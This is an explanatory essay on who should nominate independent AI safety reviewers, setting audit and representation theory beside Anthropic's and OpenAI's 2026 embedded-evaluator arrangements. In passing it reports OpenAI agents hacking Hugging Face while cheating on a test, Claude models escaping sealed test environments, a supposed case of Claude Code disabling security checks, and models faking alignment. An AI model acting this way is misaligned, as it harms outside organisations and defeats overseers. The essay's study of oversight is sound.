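# Who should nominate independent reviewers of AI safety: affected parties, developers or governments

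## What it means to nominate a reviewer, and who claims the right

An independent reviewer of AI safety is an outside person or body that checks the safety claims of a developer, the company that builds an AI system. Some reviewers test models for dangerous abilities, while others inspect a company's security or study a system's effects on the people subject to it. Developers often choose their own reviewers. Governments also claim a say, as do affected parties, meaning the workers, users and members of the public who bear a system's risks without controlling it. They worry that a reviewer chosen by the company will hesitate to report bad news about it.

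Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and everyone agrees that an outsider should check it. The company proposes a testing firm that has examined its earlier products and knows the software. The health ministry proposes its own AI institute. The nurses' union proposes a university researcher who studies how hospital staff respond to automated warnings. All three could do honest, competent work, but they would probably examine different things. The firm would measure how accurate the ranking is, the institute would check whether the system complies with the law, and the researcher would study what happens when a nurse disagrees with the ranking.

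### The powers inside "choosing a reviewer"

Nominating a reviewer means proposing the candidates from whom someone chooses. It is one of at least nine powers that people tend to treat as one, though a different party can hold each.

| Power | What its holder decides | How it might work in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Setting qualifications | Who is eligible | The ministry demands a software-testing certificate, which the union's researcher lacks |
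| Nominating | Which names go on the list | The union puts forward three researchers |
| Vetoing | Which names come off, without naming a replacement | The company rejects anyone who has criticised it in print |
| Appointing | Who finally gets the post | The ministry picks one of the remaining names |
| Paying | How much work the reviewer can afford to do | The company's fee covers two weeks |
| Fixing scope and access | Which questions the reviewer asks, and of what material | The company opens its test results and withholds its log of errors on the wards |
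| Approving publication | What everyone else learns | The company reads the report first and can cut passages |
| Renewing | Whether the reviewer gets the next job | The company hires someone else next year |
| Removing | Whether the reviewer finishes this one | A new minister ends the review |

The powers to nominate, appoint, veto and set qualifications affect one another. A party that nominates can fill the list with people it trusts, leaving the appointing party to choose only among them. An unlimited veto is close to a power of appointment, because its holder can keep rejecting names until it gets one it likes. Qualification rules narrow the field before anyone is nominated, and they attract less notice. For example, a rule that every reviewer must have five years' experience of testing commercial models would leave mostly people who have earned their living from developers.

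A company can also let someone else choose the reviewer and lose very little, if it still sets the terms of the review. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a voluntary audit that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned from an outside consultancy, ORCAA. HireVue controlled the scope of the audit, which covered the documentation of a single candidate assessment and included no independent evaluation of HireVue's data or models. HireVue also ran the public announcements through its own press channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. If HireVue's harshest critic had nominated the auditor on the same terms, that auditor would have read the same documents. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped to frame the auditors' questions in what they called a "cooperative audit".

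Raji and colleagues compared these cases with audit schemes in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, mainly in the United States. They concluded that an audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit when the audited company selects and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

The power to renew a reviewer's appointment is easy to overlook because its holder can use it by doing nothing. Some studies reviewed by Raji and colleagues found that car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones, and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that gave them a bad result. Owners can't dismiss an inspector, but they can put pressure on one by going elsewhere. Another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected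 before. That finding doesn't settle how long a reviewer should stay, since a returning reviewer also understands the company better.

Older fields have a partial remedy. Every scheme in the survey that lets the audited party select and pay its auditor also requires accreditation, so the audited party does not decide who is qualified. American laws on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against safety goals, divide the powers in a similar way. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, but the developer can withdraw that access unless a law or contract protects it.

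### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have argued about independence for decades, because the companies they audit pay them. The standard American definition has two parts and appears in *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, adopted in 2000. Independence in fact means that the auditor's state of mind is objective and unbiased. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

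The second part exists because nobody can observe a state of mind, and because an honest audit does little to help investors decide where to put their money if they distrust it. The International Federation of Accountants' *Exploring the IESBA Code* states that "independence of mind is not enough". Munter (2022), of the SEC's accounting office, warned that a firm also cannot prove its independence by showing that it has none of the relationships on a banned list.

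The appearance test is both stricter and fairer than it sounds. The SEC tied it to a reasonable investor with full knowledge, so a company or a union cannot disqualify a reviewer merely by voicing suspicion. The harder problem for AI is deciding who counts as the reasonable person. The accounting profession's own code, as given by the Texas accountants' society (TXCPA, 2026), replaces the investor with "a reasonable and informed third party". That fits a hospital better, but a reasonable shareholder might still see nothing wrong with a testing firm that earns a third of its income from the company, while a reasonable nurse would. The test could also rule out the other nominees, since the union's researcher may have campaigned against automated triage and the ministry's institute may answer to the minister who bought the system.

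### Grading who controls the reviewer

Professional codes usually treat independence as something a reviewer has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grades instead. One of their scales measures "principal independence", the principal being whoever controls the reviewer. To place a review on it, an auditor traces who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, using contracts and payment records that outsiders can check. The scale has four grades:

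- **Grade 0:** the AI system or its operators review their own work.
- **Grade 1:** a second team does the review, inside the same organisation and under the same managers.
- **Grade 2:** a separate organisation does the review, and the reviewed party hires and pays it. Most outside audits of algorithms are of this kind today.
- **Grade 3:** a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays the reviewer, who has access rights that the reviewer can enforce.

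The company's testing firm would get grade 2. The ministry's institute would get grade 3 if it had a legal right to the records. The union's researcher would not reach grade 3 even if the union paid for the whole review, because a union usually cannot force a software company to hand over its records.

The scale measures only a reviewer's independence from the reviewed company, so its top end does not distinguish between nominators with different interests. An appointee of a minister whose career depends on the system's success gets the same grade as an appointee of an insurer who would lose money if it failed. The scale also does not give separate weight to the powers to nominate reviewers, remove them and block publication.

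Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade two technical matters: whether the reviewer's own AI tools share components, and so blind spots, with the system under review, and whether the developer or host could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole audit. An audit therefore gets zero if the reviewer runs the developer's own model over logs that the system wrote about itself, even if a regulator appointed the reviewer.

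In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm that the company pays, working with different AI tools and tamper-proof records, finds and reports at least 77.3% of the faults that the company missed, whatever the type of fault. If a regulator appoints the reviewer and everything else stays the same, the figure rises to 85.9%. The whole gain comes from assuming that a hired firm reports 90% of the faults it catches and a third party's appointee reports all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that they chose such values rather than measured them, so their model cannot be used to estimate how much a change of appointing party is worth. The model is more useful for showing that the change may be worth little on its own, since an outside firm using the same family of AI model as the system under review finds and reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case, against 51.6% for an in-house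 team with different tools and better records.

### Authorisation, accountability and the all-affected principle

Legitimacy concerns why anyone else should accept the nominator's right to choose, and it is separate from independence, which concerns the reviewer's ties. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises its account of formal representation as having two dimensions, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is how a representative gets the position, such as by election or appointment. Accountability is either the ability of the people represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or the representative's responsiveness to them. The nurses' union does well on both if its members elect its officers and can vote them out. The company's managers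 answer to shareholders, which gives them no authority to speak for patients.

Pitkin recognised that these tests show whether someone holds a position properly, but not how well that person does the job. Accountability through punishment also suits reviewers poorly, because a union that could dismiss its nominee over an unwelcome finding would have a delegate in the hospital rather than an independent reviewer. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, offers a more suitable model. The people represented concentrate on selecting someone who already wants what they want, and then expect that person to explain decisions, with sanctions playing only a small part. For a reviewer, this would mean careful nomination, a secure term and published reasons.

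Neither test settles whose authorisation counts. The most direct argument for giving the nurses and patients a voice is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended a broad version of this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

The standard objection is that the principle is circular. Nobody can list the affected people and then let them decide, because who is affected depends on what they decide. If the reviewer passes the hospital system, it may harm patients whom it ranks too low. If the reviewer blocks it, other patients may wait longer under the old method. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, add that it is unclear whether the principle covers people whom a decision actually affects, or those whom it probably or possibly will.

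Goodin's answer, restated in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), is to include everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. This avoids the circularity, but it qualifies just about everyone in the world to vote on just about everything. Goodin accepts a single global electorate as the natural result, though he grants that it may be politically impossible. A principle that gives a farmer in Peru the same say as the nurse on the ward is little help in choosing the hospital's reviewer. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) examine a narrower rival that gives the vote to people subject to a law, and find that it has serious difficulties of its own and needs the all-affected principle alongside it.

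The alternative of giving more say to those with more at stake is difficult because measuring the stakes is often the reviewer's job. Raji and colleagues recount that until 2019, the US standards agency NIST regularly tested face-recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. It started measuring them after Gender Shades, an audit by the outside group Algorithmic Justice League. For years, NIST had overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Before anyone measured this, the people with perhaps the strongest claim to nominate a reviewer would have struggled to prove it.

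### The case for each claimant

Developers know their systems best and control access to them. A reviewer the company trusts may see material that a stranger would need a court order to get. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than outside ones at the time and were a sensible starting point. It also judged them unlikely to be sufficient, since people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Car owners' choice of inspectors suggests that the same conflict of interest arises when a developer chooses an outside reviewer. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them about the skills a reviewer needs, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the reviewer.

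Governments can compel access, and in a democracy voters can remove them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine high-risk auditing regimes in the United States. They found that public bodies were most involved where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, and checking a company's claims was costly and exposed sensitive information. They think advanced AI fits that description, and want public bodies directly involved in the safety-critical testing of models. Their study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work, so it is better evidence that public control is normal in such fields than that it succeeds.

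Government nomination is also expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff, while a 2022 bill in the US Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission. The more serious worry is that a ministry that has promised shorter waiting times has political reasons to want the hospital system approved, so its nominee may serve the ministry instead of the mandate. This is a form of capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the reviewed party or a patron. Distance from the developer does not prevent it.

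The affected parties have the clearest claim, because they get hurt if the review is wrong. They may also ask questions that nobody else thinks to ask. Raji and colleagues observe that companies that build policing software naturally focus on what the police who buy it want, although the residents whom officers watch with it may want something different. But these residents often lack the vocabulary to describe what went wrong or the evidence to prove it. A union can make up for this by nominating an outside expert, as the nurses did.

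Agreement on a spokesman is harder to obtain from outside. Goodin suggests that when people cannot speak for themselves, a guardian may do so if the guardian knows their interests and is willing to act on them even against his or her own. Nurses know a good deal about what emergency patients need, but they also have views about staffing and workload that patients may not share, and no patient voted for their union. A patients' association could volunteer instead, but most of next year's emergency patients do not yet know they will be patients, so they can neither authorise nor dismiss it. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes the general difficulty that unelected representatives who create their own constituency escape both the prior authorisation and the later accountability that elections are supposed to provide.

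## How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the AI models Claude and ChatGPT, chose their own evaluators before anyone had settled who should nominate them. In September 2026 their chief executives publicly made nearly the same promise: to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By mid-November both companies had signed up evaluators, on very different terms. Because the companies do similar work and made similar promises, the differences give a fair idea of how much depends on the developer when it chooses its own evaluators.

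The promise followed accidents at both companies that summer. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Claude models also got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal and into the real systems of outside organisations. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and then turned to Anthropic's incidents.

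The Hugging Face investigation showed how little outsiders can do on a short visit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers at first had two days at OpenAI, and later invitations brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

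On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging developers to improve their models more slowly. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes his proposal that every company building the most advanced models should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company that day.

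Nobody had agreed what "employee-like access" meant, so each company could decide for itself what it had promised. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had pointed out that there was no common way even to describe how much access an evaluator has. They noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means, and that evaluators often get limited information and little time.

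### Accenture and the test of independence

Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first evaluator six days after the essay. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Faculty would try to make Anthropic's models misbehave to expose their flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described embedded evaluators as people who could watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

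Anthropic chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments put AI to use, and so knows how organisations use it in practice. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for paying Accenture directly, The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic also said that in the long run the money should come from governments or from a pool, so that no company pays its own reviewer. It had already proposed this in a policy document in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The arrangement allows Accenture to evaluate other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators.

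On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, was among them. The signatories set three minimum conditions for an organisation that does this work:

- No leading AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with those companies.
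- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture meets the ownership condition because it is a separate public company. Anthropic's direct payment also complies with the letter's rule on money, as long as the fee does not depend on what Faculty reports. However, the arrangement falls far short of the condition on other business.

Anthropic and Accenture had formed a multiyear partnership in 2025 to bring AI into companies, with plans to train 30,000 people on Claude. Anthropic said at the time that the partnership's first product combined Claude Code, its programming tool, with Accenture's services for software departments. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. It had also projected that its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other key AI partners would more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To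 Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

Suppose that Faculty's evaluators find that Claude Code sometimes switches off security checks to finish a task, while their colleagues elsewhere in Accenture are selling it to banks. Even without an order to bury the finding, a suggestion to call it "rare" in the summary could be enough to play it down. For much the same reason, American regulators have long worried about accountants who sell consulting to the companies they audit. Moving Faculty's fee into a common pool would not affect Accenture's income from selling Claude Code.

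In October Anthropic published four requirements of its own for evaluators of advanced models. Evaluators must have the expertise to notice when a test goes wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. This independence requirement is easier to meet than the one in the researchers' letter. A firm of Accenture's size can do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so it might satisfy Anthropic's requirement but not the letter's.

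An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, puts more weight on access. The framework, which has 47 co-authors, appeared in January 2026 as the founding document of AVERI, a new organisation led by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. It defined four "AI Assurance Levels" and, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), argued that credible audits depend on deep access. The announcement of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, seemed to meet that demand because it promised access like an employee's. But a month later Anthropic said that only METR had such access, and described its other partnerships as early-stage and more limited.

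### The White House Accord

The US government had a chance to take over some of these choices on September 29, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement of how companies should control their most advanced models. Under the accord, companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider also assesses it, and a committee of the company's board oversees all three.

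The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each company's commitment to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitment names nobody else to choose the auditor, so in practice each company picks its own. An independent committee of the company's board must oversee the auditors and receive their reports, which may help if a manager tries to hide a bad result. But the directors on that committee still serve the company. The commitment also leaves "independent" undefined, so a company could call Accenture an independent evaluator without breaking the commitment.

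The Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which gives them a good deal of influence over who counts as qualified. An executive order issued the same day directed the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, but it gave officials no say over the reviewers.

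The signatories allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump, however, praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Tom's Guide mentions that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the AI industry at about this time, but investigating companies does not involve appointing their reviewers.

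Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her question is still a fair one. Raji and colleagues found that older audit schemes that let a company choose and pay its auditor at least require the auditor to be accredited. The Accord also lets a company choose and pay its auditor, but it doesn't require accreditation.

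### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged communications or the models' architecture.

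Architecture is the most debatable item on that list. Anthropic fears leaks because the same evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason. METR keeps the six apart from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. The fear is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August, in its list of announcements, *Updates*, that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

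METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes them:

- On the first tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
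- On the second, an evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove certain details, and the evaluator can object to the removals in public.
- On the third, an evaluator gets access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

METR can therefore publish its own view of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can only require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may describe these cuts publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For example, if METR reported that a safeguard had failed and Anthropic cut some details of how it had trained the model, readers would still learn of the failure. METR could also tell them if it thought the missing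 details mattered.

SecureBio's position is much weaker. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Someone at SecureBio deciding how sharply to word a criticism knows that Anthropic will also decide whether to grant these. Any reviewer who hopes to be renewed faces this kind of pressure, and the tiers add to it because a reviewer can now hope to move up as well.

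Anthropic did not offer METR these terms from the start. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. METR had some bargaining power because it did not need Anthropic's money and Amodei had already made his promise in public. A smaller or poorer evaluator might have had to accept whatever Anthropic offered.

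Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangers before they reach the public, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The two differ greatly in how reviewers are nominated, because banks do not pick their examiners, while Anthropic picked METR and also decides which tier each evaluator belongs to.

### The dispute over METR's independence

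METR looks far more independent than Accenture, but it has also faced political attacks. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that it is independent, pointing to its connections with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and when its talks with Anthropic began, the plan was for METR to fund the work itself. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

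METR's reply does not fully answer Sacks's charge. Its rule covers money from AI companies and the people who run them, while Sacks complained about investors and staff. A donor who owned Anthropic shares could give to METR without breaking the rule, which also does not cover friendships between researchers. None of this shows that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. But METR could satisfy all three conditions in the researchers' letter and still fail to persuade someone who shares Sacks's suspicion, because the letter covers ownership, business and pay but not personal connections.

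Many people qualified to do this work would face some version of the complaint. The field is a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that work closely with the developers. Brundage, whose organisation argues for deeper audits, came from OpenAI. Excluding anyone with friends at a leading AI company would rule out many of the people who know how to test an AI model. The work might then go to large general firms like Accenture, which have commercial ties instead.

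METR's record shows that a reviewer given access by a developer can find embarrassing problems and publish them. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported "several novel vulnerabilities". In October, after a similar exercise with a Redwood researcher, it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's equivalent system. But no reviewer chosen by anyone other than the developers did the same tests, so nobody can say what METR missed or phrased too kindly.

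METR's familiarity with Anthropic could also affect its reviews. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports on the danger of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026, and a section of Anthropic's risk report in May. After the six moved in, METR published reviews of two further sections, on 20 October and 5 November. The supplier inspectors in the earlier study were more lenient with firms they had inspected before, and METR could be too. It could equally become better at spotting what has changed since the last report. Occasionally using a different evaluator and comparing the results would help to show which is happening.

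Independent funding also pays for less work. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years, about 28 times what METR had raised in those six months. The sums cover different periods and activities, but the gap helps explain why Anthropic paid Accenture directly instead of waiting for a common fund to be set up.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to sign its agreements, and did so after a dispute with its own staff. In October it fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson said the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak,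 and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputed this. It said it remained committed to embedding external assessors, was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks.

Both accounts could be accurate. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has cleared may well be breaking a confidentiality rule, and may be doing it to give the evaluator what the review needs. The public statements don't specify what information the three passed on, or to whom, so they don't establish whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, an employee who has noticed a problem at OpenAI now has to wonder whether they will lose their job for speaking frankly to an evaluator. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so they were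 the sort of people an outside evaluator would most want to meet.

Balesni later added that, the week he left, he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own assignment:

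- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run METR sets its own priorities. A broader second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover.
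- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will use its tools to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz criticised the programme but called these four good picks, objecting instead to their assignments. Amodei had proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is doing so. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of how a developer's AI agents might go wrong, in which researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that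 the agreed scope was narrower.

In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and decides which of its staff they can talk to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. Transluce can speak only with researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo works from a similar list, though it can ask to talk to other people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before they have a substantive conversation. These rules make it very hard for employees to speak to assessors in confidence, and after the October dismissals few would want to.

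Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". An assessor that is limited to approved contacts and can't see everyday conversations will mostly learn about problems it already knew to ask about.

Under their agreement, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means.

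If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a week during training, Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo has to find the gap in the monitoring records or leave the outage out of its report. It can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a great deal of influence over whether Apollo can report facts that exist only in people's memories, such as who objected to a decision and what their managers replied.

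Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire has a different problem, which is that it looks more like a supplier to OpenAI than an independent reviewer. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares its assignment to contract work. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire is in fact independent, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying it still makes it look less so.

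OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the programme fulfils the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord requires so little. The programme falls short of Altman's stricter September pledge because the assessors do not have an employee's access. They stay for a few weeks or months, talk to approved colleagues and cannot read the company's messages.

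### The terms compared

The table sets Anthropic's two main arrangements beside OpenAI's agreement with Apollo.

| Power | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the organisation | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Paying | Anthropic | METR's own funds | Unclear |
| Deciding which employees may talk | Anthropic promised direct contact with staff | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees |
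| Removing material from reports | Unclear | Anthropic, within narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |
| Protesting in public | Unclear | METR can say whether cuts were justified | Apollo can explain how cuts and refusals limit its conclusions |

The developer chose the organisation in every column, but almost everything else varies. This counts against the view that the choice of reviewer settles how independent a review will be. METR, for example, works with both companies. Its people can follow a question across much of the business at Anthropic, but at OpenAI they study one training run, so the two reviews differ greatly in what they could discover.

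Who nominates the evaluators still matters. OpenAI mostly chose assessors whom outsiders respect, then restricted what they could see and whom they could meet. Anthropic promised Accenture generous access, but Accenture sells Anthropic's products. An outsider with the power to nominate could have prevented the problem with Accenture, but would have needed control over scope and interviews to address OpenAI's restrictions.

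METR is between grades 2 and 3 on the scale of independence that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. It ranks above the hired firms at grade 2 because it takes no money from Anthropic, but it falls short of grade 3 because its access depends on Anthropic's promise. If Anthropic ended that access, METR could complain, but no law requires the company to continue it.

A developer can also give up some control by technical means. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind staff have described an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company cannot prepare its model for them. The staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. It protects one part of a review, whoever nominated the reviewer, but does not help with interviews or decisions about what to publish.

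### Speed and the power to choose

The best argument for letting the companies choose is that nobody else could have arranged this so quickly. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had four agreements after 65 days. The Accord created no public body to appoint evaluators, and a new one would have had to recruit from a field with only a handful of small organisations. The companies could also offer material that a court might have taken years to obtain. OpenAI acted voluntarily, so even its modest programme is a gain, and METR's earlier discoveries suggest that limited access can reveal real faults.

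Experts complained in October that the companies still decide who reviews them, CNA reported. Mother Jones added that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. Assessors still need an invitation, as they did a year earlier, when OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) of "inviting external experts" to test its models.

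Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first evaluators themselves because it was faster, but that doesn't entitle them to choose the next ones. Anthropic already treats its own payments to evaluators as temporary and wants pooled or public funds to replace them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also told CNBC that the problem is partly money. But Anthropic would still choose its evaluator under a common fund unless whoever ran the fund made that choice too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closer to addressing who should choose when he welcomed embedded evaluators and warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

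Organisations that AI models have broken into cannot choose the evaluators as long as developers do. Hugging Face may become a partial exception, because Anthropic is in early talks with it about evaluation. This would involve an organisation that an AI system has harmed, but Anthropic would have invited it, and the harm came from OpenAI's agents.

Both companies could have shared the choice without a law requiring it. Anthropic could have asked the signatories of the September letter to propose three organisations, kept the right to reject any that could not protect its secrets, and probably still had a team in place by the end of October. The signatories might well have proposed METR, but their own conditions would have ruled out Accenture.

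## Meta's Oversight Board, a review body that a company started

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave up some control over choosing its reviewers years before Anthropic and OpenAI recruited theirs. Its Oversight Board hears appeals from users who think the company was wrong to take down a post or leave one up. The Board rules on speech and does not test AI models, but it has to become independent of the company that created and funds it.

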